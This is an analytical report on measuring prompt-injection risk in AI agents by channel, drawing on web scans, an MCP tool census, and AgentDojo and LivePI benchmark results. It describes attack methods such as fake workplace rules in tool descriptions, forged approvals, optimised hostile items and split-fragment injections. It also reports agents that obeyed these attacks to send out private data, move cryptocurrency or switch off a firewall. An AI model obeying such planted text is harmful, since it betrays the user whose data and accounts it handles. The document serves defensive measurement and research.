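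These are lower bounds, because the search missed instructions in unfamiliar wording and many in languages other than English, and the archive contains little from behind logins. A site could also show an instruction only to AI agents and serve the archive's crawler a clean page. But a careless search can also overcount. Most of the early matches in Google's own scan of Common Crawl were educational material about prompt injection. That scan covered two to three billion pages a month, including blogs, forums and comment sections but not social media, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Khodayari and colleagues report that Google saw malicious injections rise by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

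Few planted instructions are attempts at theft. In the larger sample of 15,387, only 13 were meant to extract secrets. The biggest group (8,894) was meant to disrupt whatever was reading the page, for example by telling it to return random numbers. In addition, 4,093 were meant to keep AI systems from reusing personal information or copyrighted text, and 3,096 were meant to expose bots, for example by asking any AI to include a particular word in its reply. (Some instructions belong to several groups.) A job site that tries to catch automated applications with such a request is technically planting an instruction, but it isn't the kind of attacker the office assistant's owner worries about.

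At one page in 124,000, an assistant that fetched 10,000 random pages a year would have about an 8% chance of meeting at least one planted instruction of any kind. Real browsing isn't random, though, and the rate varies with a site's popularity. Khodayari and colleagues found lower rates on the 10,000 most popular sites and higher rates on those ranked between 100,000 and a million. Someone attacking a particular company would also plant instructions on a page that its staff are likely to visit.

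The web figures can't be used as estimates for email or code repositories either. Barracuda found phishing emails with planted instructions, and an attacker who sends email can choose the recipient rather than wait for a visit. In a code repository, one line in a popular project could reach every coding agent that installs it. The rate of planted instructions per message or per project might be much higher or lower than the rate per web page, and the harm from a single case could be quite different.

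### A census of MCP tools

Zhao and colleagues asked how many tools could expose an agent to attack, rather than how prevalent attacks are. They focused on one kind of attack, in which an agent reads an attacker's text, then reads something private and finally sends it out. They therefore looked for a class of tool for each step: tools that ingest outside content, tools that read private data and tools that can send text over the network.

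The researchers collected servers from two hosting sites and one open-source list, keeping only those that run with a standard one-line command. A program connected to each server and requested its list of tools. A language model then read the names, descriptions and schemas of all the server's tools together and assigned classes, with more than one allowed per tool. Three reviewers checked the model's decisions and settled disagreements by majority vote. This stage flagged 5,666 tools, or 46% of the total.

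A tool can do less than its description says, so the team next ran the flagged tools in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Where possible, they put recognisable text on outside pages and fake secrets in private files, so they could tell from the logs whether a tool had fetched, read or sent them. A language model went through the logs, and the reviewers checked its conclusions. They confirmed 1,062 tools (8.7% of all tools) on 370 servers (27.2%).

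| Class | Tools | Share of 12,230 tools | Servers | Share of 1,360 servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ingests outside content | 487 | 4.0% | 128 | 9.4% |
| Reads private data | 406 | 3.3% | 155 | 11.4% |
| Reaches the network | 190 | 1.6% | 96 | 7.1% |

(The tool counts add up once one allows for 19 tools in more than one class. The published breakdown of servers is off by one or two.)

The headline figure of 27.2% is the share of servers that could supply *part* of an attack chain. Only two servers, and only two individual tools, cover all three steps. One of these tools runs any command it receives, so an agent could use it to fetch a page, open a file and upload the contents. Otherwise, an attacker needs the user to have installed several servers that together cover the three steps, as many users have.

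Zhao and colleagues compared the model's sorting with the reviewers' final labels. In the first stage, precision (the share of the model's assigned classes that the reviewers agreed with) was 85.5%, and recall (the share of correct classes that the model found) was 98.0%. After the team ran the tools, precision rose to 95.1% and recall to 98.8%. These figures are good, but the reviewers saw the model's reasoning and answer before giving their own, which may have made them more likely to agree with it. The reviewers' agreement with one another was 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

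The larger uncertainty is the drop from 5,666 tools to 1,062. The confirmed total is probably too low, because a tool that failed the second stage could still be harmful. About 30% of the servers needed accounts or access keys that the team could not easily get, others needed a database or a desktop program, and several didn't run reliably.

The count of ingestion tools may be too low for another reason. Among 54 servers for communication and email, only three count as ingesting outside content, against nine that read private data and 20 that reach the network. A tool that reads a mailbox both exposes private mail and brings in whatever strangers have sent. Zhao and colleagues used a Gmail reading tool as the entry point for one of their test attacks. If the classification usually put mail readers only in the private-data class, it missed some of the most exposed channels. The classification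 of a server for Hacker News, a discussion site, is similarly puzzling. It has nine tools in the network class and none in the ingestion class, although people mainly visit the site to read other people's posts.

### Making an inventory automatically

Readers can also use the first stage of the census to inventory their own agent's tools. The configuration lists the agent's servers, each server lists its tools on request, and a model or a person sorts them. For each server, the whole census took about 11 minutes of computer time and nine and a half minutes of reviewers' time. The office assistant's three servers would take roughly an hour.

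Rapid7, a security company, applied a similar method to public MCP projects. Its researcher searched for code that uses the protocol's software kit, dropped the projects that would not run and read the schemas of the rest. The tools could open files, make web requests and query databases, among other things, and the ability to run arbitrary code was the rarest. Rapid7 recommends looking closely at what each schema permits. This helps when counting channels because a fetch tool limited to one company's own site is open to far fewer authors than one that accepts any web address.

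Reading configurations misses the agent's memory and any tools that are built into the agent and never pass through a server. A description may also be wrong or out of date. A schema for a tool called read_file shows that the tool takes a file name, but not who can edit the file.

Sometimes the person counting channels has no access to the agent's configuration, for instance when a company buys the agent from a supplier. SANS Institute's *Interrogators* (2025) presents a program that questions such an agent through its ordinary chat interface. The program first asks what the agent can do in general terms, then asks which tools it uses for each ability. The researcher tested the program on three versions of a deliberately insecure banking agent, running it 20 times on each.

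On the basic version, the program found both of the agent's functions in 19 of 20 runs and neither in the remaining run. On a version without any tools, it never falsely reported one. The third version had an extra set of Gmail tools from an MCP server, and the results depended on the order of discovery. The program found the first nine functions in every run, but it found the tool for removing labels from emails in 75% of runs and the tool for replying to emails in only 45%. The researcher attributes the misses to a cap of five rounds of questions, which was too low for so many tools.

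Repeating the interrogation should help, but raising the cap seems the better remedy. If each run had an independent 45% chance of finding the reply tool, five runs would find it at least once 95% of the time. The runs are probably not independent, though, because the cap cuts off the same late part of the list each time. The program also recorded some tools twice or under garbled names, which would inflate a count. When a tool is another agent, the program does not question that agent, so the inventory omits everything the second agent reads.

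Both methods produce a list of tools, but neither shows who can write to the sources those tools read. For the office assistant, that depends partly on the drive's sharing settings and the chat's membership list, both of which can change without any change to the agent.

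## How attack success differs between channels

An inventory lists the places where untrusted text can enter an agent, but not how often attacks through each one succeed. A plain count is enough only if those rates are similar. When researchers moved one attack between two places in an agent's prompt, and when they attacked a live agent through seven channels, success depended heavily on the channel. The weakest channel for one model was often not the weakest for another.

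### How AgentDojo tests an agent

Much of this research uses AgentDojo, a benchmark that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024. It simulates an agent's tools and data in four suites: banking, Slack (a workplace chat application), travel, and workspace (office work). Each suite has *user tasks*, such as paying a bill, and *injection tasks*, which are attackers' goals, such as sending money to another account. In each test, the agent works on a user task while its prompt also contains instructions to carry out an injection task.

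The agent's tool calls change the simulated accounts and mailboxes. After each run, a program checks the resulting state and the record of tool calls to see whether the attacker's goal was achieved, for instance whether the money moved. This check needs no human or model as judge and gives the same result every time, but it can miss an attack that succeeds by an unexpected route. Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, had to correct three of the banking checks for this reason. The agent's *utility* is the share of legitimate user tasks it completes when there is no attack.

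Two attack success rates from AgentDojo may still not be comparable, because they can define success differently. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes a competition in which people attacked ten models and five defences on AgentDojo tasks. Their attacks counted only if the agent completed both the user's task and the attacker's. The paper's automated attacks had to achieve only the attacker's goal, which is easier.

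### One attack in two places

Sakib and colleagues used AgentDojo to compare tool outputs with tool descriptions. They gave the agent a tool controlled by the attacker, and appended the attack to the tool's output in half of the runs and to its description in the other half. The attack text, the tasks, the other tools and the success checks stayed the same. The attack posed as a workplace rule under which the tool would corrupt its output unless the agent first completed another step, which was the attacker's goal. The team ran 13 models from six developers on all four suites, for 6,830 attempts.

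Attacks in tool outputs succeeded 37.5% of the time on average, and attacks in tool descriptions 31.5%. Someone who saw only these averages would give the two channels similar weights. For many of the individual models, that would be badly wrong:

| Model | ASR through tool output | ASR through tool description |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 8.8% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 29.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.4% | 44.6% |
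| Mistral-Large | 61.6% | 53.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 32.3% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.9% | 6.8% |

A buyer comparing Gemini-3-Flash with GPT-4.1 would choose Gemini after testing tool outputs and GPT-4.1 after testing tool descriptions. Of the 78 pairs among the 13 models, 35 (44.9%) change order between the two channels. Two unrelated rankings would disagree on about half of the pairs, so a model's rank on one channel is a very weak predictor of its rank on the other. Gemini-3-Flash, GPT-4.1 or both appear in 19 of the 35 reversals. Without these two models, the share of pairs that change order falls to 29% (16 of 55).

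Attack success also depends on the kind of work. Attacks in tool outputs succeeded 58.2% of the time in the Slack suite but only 10.2% of the time in the workspace suite, the closest of the four to the office assistant's job. The attacker's goal also made a large difference. Sakib and colleagues found that models differed more in how they reacted to particular injection tasks than in how they reacted to the two channels.

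They also tested whether a single adjustment for tool descriptions, the same for every model, could explain the results. A statistical model that let each language model react to the channels in its own way fitted far better. (The paper gives two values for the test statistic, 1,036.4 and 1,351.5, from slightly different calculations. Either is overwhelming.)

Using identical text in both channels makes the comparison fairer, but not perfectly even. The model sees a tool's description before it does anything, but sees the tool's output only if it calls the tool, so some of the difference may reflect which tools a model tends to call. The wording also suits a description better, since a rule about what to do *before* using a tool makes less sense once the tool has run. When Sakib and colleagues removed parts of the message from the description, the ASR on a subset of vulnerable models rose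 from 42.2% to between 46.7% and 58.3%. A bare instruction with no cover story still worked 21.7% of the time. The result therefore does not depend on one phrase, but all of these messages are variants of the same attack, and a different kind of attack might work better through tool output.

### What a test of one channel misses

Most testing uses tool outputs. To measure how much such testing misses, Sakib and colleagues took the higher of the two attack success rates for each model and suite and subtracted the rate for tool outputs. The average gap was 9.1 percentage points, but the median model's gap was only 1.4. The gap was 65.8 points for Gemini-3-Flash and 29.4 for GPT-5.4. Without those two models, the average falls to 2.1 points.

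For most of the models, testing tool outputs alone would have been nearly good enough. But the two exceptions were the only models with an ASR below 10% on tool outputs, so a cautious buyer would have picked them. This may be a coincidence, or developers may train their models against the standard test, which would lower the ASR on that channel without lowering it on the other.

To test whether a developer could identify the weaker channel without attacking both in every new application, the team used three suites to predict, for each model, which channel would be weaker in the fourth. The prediction was right in 40 of 52 cases, or 76.9%. Always guessing "tool output" would have been right or tied in 34 of them, so 76.9% overstates how much the method helps. Attacking the predicted channel gave an ASR of 44.0%, compared with 37.5% for attacking only tool outputs and 46.5% for always attacking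 the weaker channel. With only 13 models, the confidence interval for the gain includes zero.

When the team predicted a model's weaker channel using only results from other developers' models, the ASR was 30.5%, lower than when they always tested tool outputs. Trying both channels on five pairs of tasks, then attacking through whichever looked weaker, gave an ASR of 44.1%. Five tests are far too few to estimate a rate, but they are often enough to find out which of two channels deserves more attention.

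A small follow-up experiment outside AgentDojo suggests that a model's weaker channel also depends on the surrounding software. Sakib and colleagues built four simple scenarios, such as a redirected payment, and ran four models 20 times on each channel. Gemini-3-Flash was again weak only on tool descriptions, and GPT-4.1 was again weaker on tool outputs. Llama-3.3-70B had been much weaker on outputs in AgentDojo, but here attacks succeeded 25% of the time through outputs and 75% through descriptions. The team treats the experiment as a replication because the models again differed from one another, but Llama's reversal is more important for anyone hoping to look up a model's weak channel in a table.

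### Defences that protect one channel

The same team tested three of AgentDojo's defences on three models in the banking suite. One repeats the user's request to the model. Another, called spotlighting, puts delimiters around outside text. The third, a tool filter, withholds some tools from the model based on their descriptions.

| Defence | ASR through tool output | ASR through tool description | Utility |
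|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1% | 51.1% | 64.6% |
| Repeating the request | 10.4% | 54.6% | 72.9% |
| Spotlighting | 17.4% | 53.9% | 68.8% |
| Tool filter | 0.0% | 0.0% | 27.1% |

Repeating the request nearly halved the attack success rate for tool outputs, but the rate for tool descriptions rose slightly. A developer who tested only tool outputs would report a real improvement, even though more than half of the attacks through tool descriptions still succeeded. Spotlighting made almost no difference to either channel. The small increases in utility could easily be noise.

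The tool filter stopped every attack because the model cannot read the description of a withheld tool or call it, so neither channel is open. In effect, the filter lowers the channel count separately for each task. Utility also fell by more than half, from 64.6% to 27.1%. A filter that better predicted which tools a task needs might reduce utility less, but these results don't show how much less.

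### A live agent with seven channels

AgentDojo simulates its mailboxes and bank accounts. *LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) tested attacks on a real installation of OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own machines and connect to their accounts. The installation ran on a rented server and had a working Gmail account, three chat applications, a web browser, a command line and a cryptocurrency wallet holding a little money. The researchers owned all the accounts, and the private files were fake.

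The benchmark has seven channels: group chats on WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack, the inbox, a local file, a public tutorial on the code-hosting site GitHub, and code repositories. The attacker had five goals: to email out the locations of wallet files, forward a summary of private mail, transfer cryptocurrency, switch off the firewall, and download and run a script. For the inbox, the file and the tutorial, the team combined each goal with ten ways of wording an attack, which gives 50 cases per channel. The three chat applications had one direct message per goal, or 15 cases in all, and the repositories had four cases, bringing the total to 169.

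An attack succeeded only if the attacker's text influenced what the agent did and the goal came about. GPT-5.3 judged this from the record of each run, and the team also checked for concrete effects, such as sent emails and changed firewall settings. They ran all 169 cases on five models:

| Channel | Cases | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GLM-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
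| Group chats | 15 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Inbox | 50 | 2% | 6% | 20% | 6% | 12% |
| Local file | 50 | 0% | 12% | 34% | 50% | 30% |
| Code repositories | 4 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Public web post | 50 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| All cases | 169 | 10.7% | 16.6% | 27.2% | 27.8% | 29.6% |

The averages in the bottom row depend on how many cases each channel has. Claude Opus 4.6's average is only 10.7%, but 15 of its 18 failures were in the group chats, which make up less than a tenth of the benchmark. If each of the five rows had equal weight, its rate would be 30% and the other models' would be between 44% and 52%. Neither average is right for an agent that operates mostly in a chat.

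The differences between rows also do not come from the channels alone, because the user's request varied with them. For the local file, the user asked the agent to complete the items on a to-do list in order, and the attacker had added an item. This practically invites the agent to obey the file. For the inbox, the user asked the agent to check five recent emails and reply. An assistant that only searches its shared files for a figure might resist much better than the 50% for GLM-5 suggests. (The tutorial is a puzzle by this reasoning, since the user asked the agent to follow its steps and four models still never fell for the attack.)

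In the repository attacks, unlike the rest, the attacker's code was inside a software package and ran as soon as the agent imported it. The model did not have to obey any instruction in the text, so training it to ignore injected instructions would help only if the training also made it more careful about what it installs.

### Why every group-chat attack succeeded

Five models from five developers all failed every group-chat case, which suggests a shared cause. Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban read OpenClaw's code and found a likely one. When the agent reads an email or a file, the software adds the text to the prompt labeled as a tool result. It labels group-chat messages "user", the same label it gives the owner's requests.

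Models learn to follow text labeled as the user's, which made the agent less likely to refuse. By default, OpenClaw also accepts messages from anyone in the group, and the attacks worked even from an account that could not message the agent privately. The software restricts some tools to the owner, but the prompt doesn't clearly identify which messages are the owner's.

The explanation is convincing, although the chat attacks also differed from the others in form. They addressed the agent by name and told it directly what to do, while the email attacks hid the same goals in checklists and forged approvals. Rerunning the same 15 cases with the chat messages relabelled as tool results would separate the effect of the label from that of the form. Relabelling might still not fully solve the problem, since Ye and colleagues found that wording can outweigh the label.

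This is arguably hardly prompt injection, since OpenClaw was set to take requests from everybody in the group and a stranger in the group made one. The label matters little for weighting channels. Other people can control the owner's agent through this channel, and the channel's weight comes largely from a setting and one line of code.

Some of the other differences in the table are too small to mean much. Four successes in four cases are compatible with a true rate as low as 40%. To distinguish reliably between rates of 2% and 6%, a tester would need about 375 independent cases for each, not 50. The 50 cases also aren't independent, because they reuse the same ten wordings and five goals. Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban did not repeat the runs to see how much the results vary by chance, and the judge came from the same family as one of the models it judged. These limitations do not undermine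 the contrast between 100% in the chats and 2–20% in the inbox.

The team then added a defence to OpenClaw with GPT-5.3-Codex. A filter looks for suspicious phrases in incoming text, and a set of rules allows each tool call, blocks it or sends it to a person for review. With this defence, no attack in the benchmark achieved its goal. On 123 ordinary tasks, the rules sent eight of 899 tool calls for review and blocked one. The team had written seven of the rules to protect things like the wallet, so the benchmark result does not carry over to attacks they had not thought of. But rules about actions have an advantage over the prompt-level defences in AgentDojo, because they apply whichever channel the attack came through.

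### Coding, browsers and computer use

When AI developers release a major model, they publish a *system card*, a report on its abilities and safety tests. One card from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists separate tests for coding, browser use and computer use (operating a graphical interface). These categories are coarser than channels, since a browser agent reads everything from news articles to strangers' comments, but they're still more useful than a single score.

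In results from February 2026, attack success against Claude Opus 4.6 varied widely between settings. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attack attempts failed in a constrained coding environment. On a graphical interface with extended thinking on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with Anthropic's additional safeguards.

Newer models do much better. For Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, Anthropic reports that the biggest safety gains for agents were in resistance to prompt injection, across all three settings. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on its browser agents succeeded in 129 test scenarios. On a more general test by the security company Gray Swan, the ASR after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8. Zero in 129 is an excellent result,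 but the true rate in similar scenarios could still be as high as about 2%. The browser result is also for Opus 5 in Anthropic's own software, so a company that puts the same model into a program like OpenClaw, with its labels for chat messages, can't assume the same rate.

*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's October figures for the model. GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks, in which the attacker addresses the model as a user would, and 97.13% of indirect attacks. Roughly one direct attack in 10,000 succeeded, compared with one indirect attack in 35. The indirect score is the relevant one for an agent that reads strangers' email all day, and it would be more useful if it were split by channel.

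Repeated attempts raise these rates, but by less than independent chances would. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures from a Gray Swan benchmark for a model released in 2025. One strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, ten attempts succeeded 33.6% of the time and 100 attempts 63%. If every attempt had had an independent 4.7% chance, the rates would have been 38% after ten and over 99% after 100. The likely reason is that some scenarios are easy for the attacker and others very hard, so that failing 99 times is a sign of being in a hard one. (It is not entirely clear which channel these numbers belong to. VentureBeat's *Anthropic vs OpenAI red teaming methods reveal different security priorities* describes the same series as results for coding.)

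An attack success rate (ASR) is hard to interpret without the number of attempts, and rates from different system cards are hard to compare. Opus 4.6 had an ASR of 0% in coding, while Digital Applied (2026) reports coding ASRs of 2.09% for the later Opus 4.8 and 0.41% for Claude Fable 5, both from a separate test with 200 attempts per scenario. Opus 4.8 may be less resistant to attack than Opus 4.6, but it's at least as likely that the scenarios or the attacker changed between the cards.

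### Attackers who adapt

A *fixed* attack is one that somebody wrote before the test and that stays the same whatever happens. An *adaptive* attacker tries something, looks at how the agent responded and changes the attack. Suppose a test has $N$ scenarios, and let $y_j(a)$ be 1 if attack $a$ succeeds in scenario $j$ against a given defence and 0 if it fails. For a fixed attack $a_0$ and an ideal adaptive attacker, the success rates are related as follows:

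$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} y_j(a_0) \ \le\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \max_{a}\, y_j(a)$$

The right-hand side cannot be smaller, because the adaptive attacker can always use $a_0$ and can also choose something better for each scenario. Real attackers have limited time and won't find the best attack everywhere, so their success rate is below the right-hand side. Anthropic's tests approximate the right-hand side by using a second AI model as the attacker. According to VentureBeat, this model learns from each failure over as many as 200 attempts.

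The gap between fixed and adaptive attacks tends to be largest for the defences that look best on fixed attacks. A developer who can see the test attacks will adjust the filter or train the model until those attacks fail, but a reworded version may still work. For example, spotlighting with delimiters may help against an attacker who doesn't know about them, but one who knows the delimiter can try to imitate it and make the rest of the text appear to be outside the marked passage. *The Attacker Moves Second* reports that adaptive attacks get past defences against both prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to make a model break its rules).

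A fixed set of attacks also becomes outdated. Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban mention the Agent Red Teaming competition, which collected 1.8 million submissions and became a standard private test for agents. The organisers released only a small subset of the attacks, and those do not work on the strongest current models. Dziemian and colleagues built a similar collection from their own competition, selecting 2,679 successful attacks on tool use, coding and computer use, with at most nine for each combination of model and scenario. They keep most of the attacks private but give each AI developer the full data on its own models. Sharing the data is good for security, but a later model may resist these particular attacks because its developer trained on them. Its score would then overstate how well it handles new ones.

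Bazinska and colleagues used a game to collect attacks from people, who are still good at inventing them. They froze an agent at a single moment, with everything in its prompt at that point, and let players insert an attack and see the model's output. The players produced 194,331 different attacks on ten such situations, each at three levels of difficulty. The team then used selected attacks to compare 34 models. Models with stronger reasoning were more secure, but larger models were not. Freezing one moment also makes it easy to test a single channel, because the tester can put the attack into the email or the tool description without running the whole agent.

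An attacker's ability to adapt probably also depends on the channel. In a group chat, the attacker sees the agent's replies and can try again within seconds, at least until somebody notices. An email attacker can send many messages but learns little unless the agent answers. Someone who plants text in a web page may wait weeks for a visit and learn only that the agent fetched the page. A success rate measured over 200 attempts with full feedback could be fairly realistic for the group chat but much too high for the web page.

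### Weights for the office assistant

LivePI covers all four of the office assistant's channels, so its results can serve as rough weights. They almost reverse the earlier ranking by access rights, which scored the inbox and the web 3 each and the shared files and the chat 1 each. In LivePI, attacks succeed most often through the chat, by a wide margin. The local file comes second for four of the five models, and the web post ranks last or near last for most of them.

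Ranking channels by access rights shows how hard it is to get text in front of the assistant, while ranking them by attack success rate (ASR) shows how often an attack works once the text is there. A chat with six trusted colleagues might be the safest of the four channels even at an ASR of 100%, because nobody in it wants to attack. If the owner adds a supplier's sales team to the chat, the ASR stays the same but the risk goes up sharply.

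The channel that most needs attention after the chat depends on the model. For GLM-5 it would be the shared files, where 50% of attacks succeeded, compared with 6% through the inbox. For Claude Opus 4.6 it would be the inbox, but only because one attack in 50 succeeded there and none did through the files. Switching from Opus 4.6 to GLM-5 would make the files a serious problem without changing the list of channels.

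A weight therefore belongs to a combination of model, software and channel, and the owner has to measure it again when any of them changes. The owner may overlook some changes, such as when a supplier replaces the model behind an agent without changing the product's name, or when an update to the program around the model gives chat messages a different label. The owner can check for large changes without running a full benchmark by repeating a small set of attacks in each channel, written for the assistant's own tasks, after every update. This would catch a jump from 6% to 50% but miss a change from 2% to 6%.

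## Combining several channels into one number

Once the office assistant's owner has a success rate for each channel, the owner can combine the rates into one score for the whole agent in several simple ways. A change can make the assistant look safer by one method but not by another, because the methods rest on different assumptions about what the attacker does and how often an attack that works in one channel also works in another.

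### Four rules and two bounds

Let $n$ be the number of untrusted channels and $p_i$ the probability that an attack through channel $i$ succeeds. The main candidates are:

- the plain count, $n$
- a weighted sum, $\sum_i w_i$, where $w_i$ is the weight the analyst gives channel $i$
- the maximum, $\max_i p_i$
- the chance that at least one channel lets an attack through if the channels are independent, $1 - \prod_i (1 - p_i)$

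The plain count is a weighted sum in which every channel has a weight of 1. Adding up the damage potential-effort ratios is also a weighted sum, with each channel's ratio as its weight. When success rates have been measured, the natural weight for channel $i$ is its success rate, $p_i$.

If an attacker tries every channel once, the chance of at least one success has limits that hold however the channels depend on each other:

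$$\max_i p_i \ \le\ P(\text{at least one success}) \ \le\ \min\Big(1,\ \sum_i p_i\Big)$$

An attacker who tries every channel does at least as well as one who tries only the weakest, which gives the lower bound. The sum is an upper bound because it double-counts cases where the attack works through two channels. The independence formula always gives a value between these bounds.

For an agent running GPT-5.3-Codex, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban found success rates of 20% through the inbox, 34% through a local file, 0% through a web post and 100% through group chats. Applied to the office assistant, the rules give:

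| Channels connected | Count | Maximum | Independence formula | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inbox, files, web | 3 | 34% | 47.2% | 54% |
| Inbox, files | 2 | 34% | 47.2% | 54% |
| Inbox, web | 2 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Inbox, files, web, chat | 4 | 100% | 100% | 154% |

Starting from the first row, removing the web changes nothing except the count. Removing the files instead cuts the independence figure by more than half, and adding the chat makes success certain. Each of these changes moves the count by exactly one. (The 154% in the last row is obviously not a probability, so the upper bound there is 100%.)

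All of these percentages are shares of test cases, not probabilities that a real office will have an incident in a given year. The independence figure of 47.2% is the chance that at least one attempt would succeed if someone made one LivePI-style attempt through each of the three channels and the channels were independent.

The bounds can be read as counts of combinations because LivePI used the same 50 combinations of wording and goal for the inbox, the file and the web post. Ten combinations worked through the inbox and 17 through the file. If all ten were among the 17, then 17 of the 50 combinations (34%) worked through at least one of these two channels. If none were, 27 (54%) did. If the two channels were independent, the expected number would be about 24. A tester who keeps the run records can count the actual number instead of assuming independence.

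The web's measured rate of zero comes from only 50 cases, so the true rate could be as high as about 6%. If it were 6%, the first-row figure that assumes independence would be about 50%, and disconnecting the web might help a little.

Averaging the rates can make the score worse when an owner closes a channel. LivePI's overall rate for GPT-5.3-Codex, 27.2%, is an average over all 169 cases. Without the 50 web cases it would be 38.7%, so disconnecting the web would make the score worse. Under the four rules above, closing a channel at least never does this.

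### Items and attempts

A channel's $p_i$ depends on how much the agent reads through it. Suppose the assistant reads $m_i$ items a year through channel $i$, a share $h_i$ of them are hostile, and a hostile item succeeds with probability $q_i$. If the items are independent, then

$$p_i = 1 - (1 - h_i q_i)^{m_i}$$

With 10,000 emails a year, one hostile email in 10,000 and LivePI's 20% success rate, the chance of at least one compromise through the inbox is about 18%. With ten times as many hostile emails, the chance is about 86%. For a chat among trusted colleagues, $h_i$ is close to zero, so even a success rate of 100% adds little risk, although the plain count is the same in all three cases.

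These numbers are only illustrations, because nobody has good figures for $h_i$ in an ordinary office inbox. But they suggest a better use for the weighted sum. The expected number of successful attacks in a year is

$$\sum_i m_i h_i q_i$$

The expected number of incidents is the sum across channels whether or not the attacks are independent, because expected values always add. In the email example, it is 0.2 a year, or 2 after the tenfold rise. An owner can therefore estimate how many incidents to plan for without knowing how the channels depend on each other, but needs that information to calculate the chance of at least one incident.

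Repeated attempts by one attacker may not be independent either. In Gray Swan's benchmark, they raised the chance of a successful attack by less than independence would predict, probably because some scenarios are much easier for the attacker than others.

### One model behind every channel

Channels can depend on each other too, because one model reads all of them. Imagine that half of an attacker's wordings work on 40% of attempts through the inbox and 68% through the files, while the other half never work. The averages are the 20% and 34% that LivePI found. But the chance that a randomly chosen wording gets through at least one of the two channels is

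$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 - 0.60 \times 0.32\big) = 40.4\%$$

which is below the 47.2% that independence would give. In general, if whatever makes an attack work in one channel also helps it in the others, the independence formula gives too high a figure.

The combined estimate can also be too low. A forged approval may suit an email thread, while an extra task may suit a to-do list. If different attacks work in different channels, they overlap less than they would by chance, and the true figure for the inbox and the files rises towards 54%. Overlap is more likely when channels share a model, but the tests described so far do not show how much there is.

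The attacker's choice of channel matters at least as much. An attacker who knows the rates and has one attempt will pick the channel with the highest rate, so the maximum is the right score for that attacker. Adding a channel then changes the score only if its rate is higher than all the others. The sum is better suited to many attackers who send the same text everywhere without studying the target.

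The maximum also has to cover only channels that the attacker can write to. By LivePI's rates, the highest success rate is 20% for a stranger who can email the assistant or publish a web page, 34% for a supplier who can edit the shared files, and 100% for a member of the group chat. An owner who quotes only the 100% figure is describing an attack by an insider or by someone who has taken over a member's account.

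### Attacks that use several sources

The rules so far treat each channel as a single unit, but an agent may read a hundred items from a channel at once, most of them harmless. *ObliInjection* (Wang, Jia and Gong, 2025) tested whether the harmless items dilute a hostile one. It used three tasks: summarising 100 product reviews, summarising six news articles, and answering a question from ten documents. The attacker controlled one item in each set and did not know where it would appear in the prompt.

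To build the hostile item, Wang and colleagues had a language model write stand-in reviews or articles. They shuffled these together with the hostile item many times and adjusted its text until the target model was likely, on average across the different orders, to produce the attacker's chosen sentence. This requires access to the target model's weights, which an attacker has if they are public.

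An older attack that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions succeeded 5.9% of the time among 100 reviews, so harmless items may dilute crude attacks somewhat. The optimised item succeeded 99.0% of the time among the reviews, 98.7% among the articles and 99.6% among the documents, averaged over seven open models. One defence generated 50 summaries, each with one random review left out, and took the majority result. The optimised item still succeeded 99.3% of the time, which is unsurprising, since leaving out one review in 100 usually leaves the hostile one in.

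The seven models were fairly small, and the attack only changed what they wrote, without triggering any tool. On GPT-4o, an older commercial model whose weights are not public, the attack succeeded 24% of the time when the attacker had no access to the model, and 95.2% when the attacker could query it about 120,000 times and see the probabilities it assigned to possible next words. A determined attacker may therefore be able to overcome dilution, so a large volume of ordinary email is not reliable protection. If 1% of a shop's reviews were hostile, a random batch of 100 would include at least one hostile review 63% of the time.

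An attacker can also split an instruction across several items so that no single item contains all of it. In *Divide and Inject*, Lee, Wei and colleagues (2026) split each malicious instruction into two fragments and added a cue that prompted the agent to combine them. They tested seven models on email, GitHub and Slack tasks, with 81 combinations of task and attacker's goal per model. A second language model revised the fragments after each failure, for up to 129 runs of the agent per combination.

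The attack succeeded 61.4% of the time on average when both fragments were in one long piece of content. The same search succeeded 32.8% of the time when the complete instruction was in one place with no added filler text. In a smaller comparison on four of the models, fragments without filler never worked, while fragments spread through about 8,000 tokens of filler worked 75.3% of the time.

The most relevant result for combining channels comes from a test in which Lee and colleagues put the fragments in separate tool outputs. The average success rate was 40.7% with 8,000 tokens of filler and 47.6% with 16,000. With 16,000 tokens, the rate was 96.3% against Ministral-3-14B, 3.7% against Qwen-3.6-27B and zero against GPT-5.6-Luna. Each test used only one kind of service, so the experiment doesn't directly show that an attack can be divided between, say, an inbox and a web page. But the agent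 puts both into the same prompt, and there is no obvious reason the attack would need both outputs to come from the same service.

Testing each channel on its own could miss such an attack. When Lee and colleagues removed one fragment from successful single-content attacks, the remaining fragments worked between 0% and 29.3% of the time, depending on the model, the service and the fragment removed. A filter that checks items one at a time could also miss the attack, because each item may look harmless.

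This also weakens the upper bound. The sum $\sum_i p_i$ covers attacks that succeed through a single channel, and a divided attack belongs to no single channel. If $p_S$ is the chance that a divided attack succeeds, the bound becomes

$$P(\text{compromise}) \ \le\ \min\Big(1,\ \sum_i p_i + p_S\Big)$$

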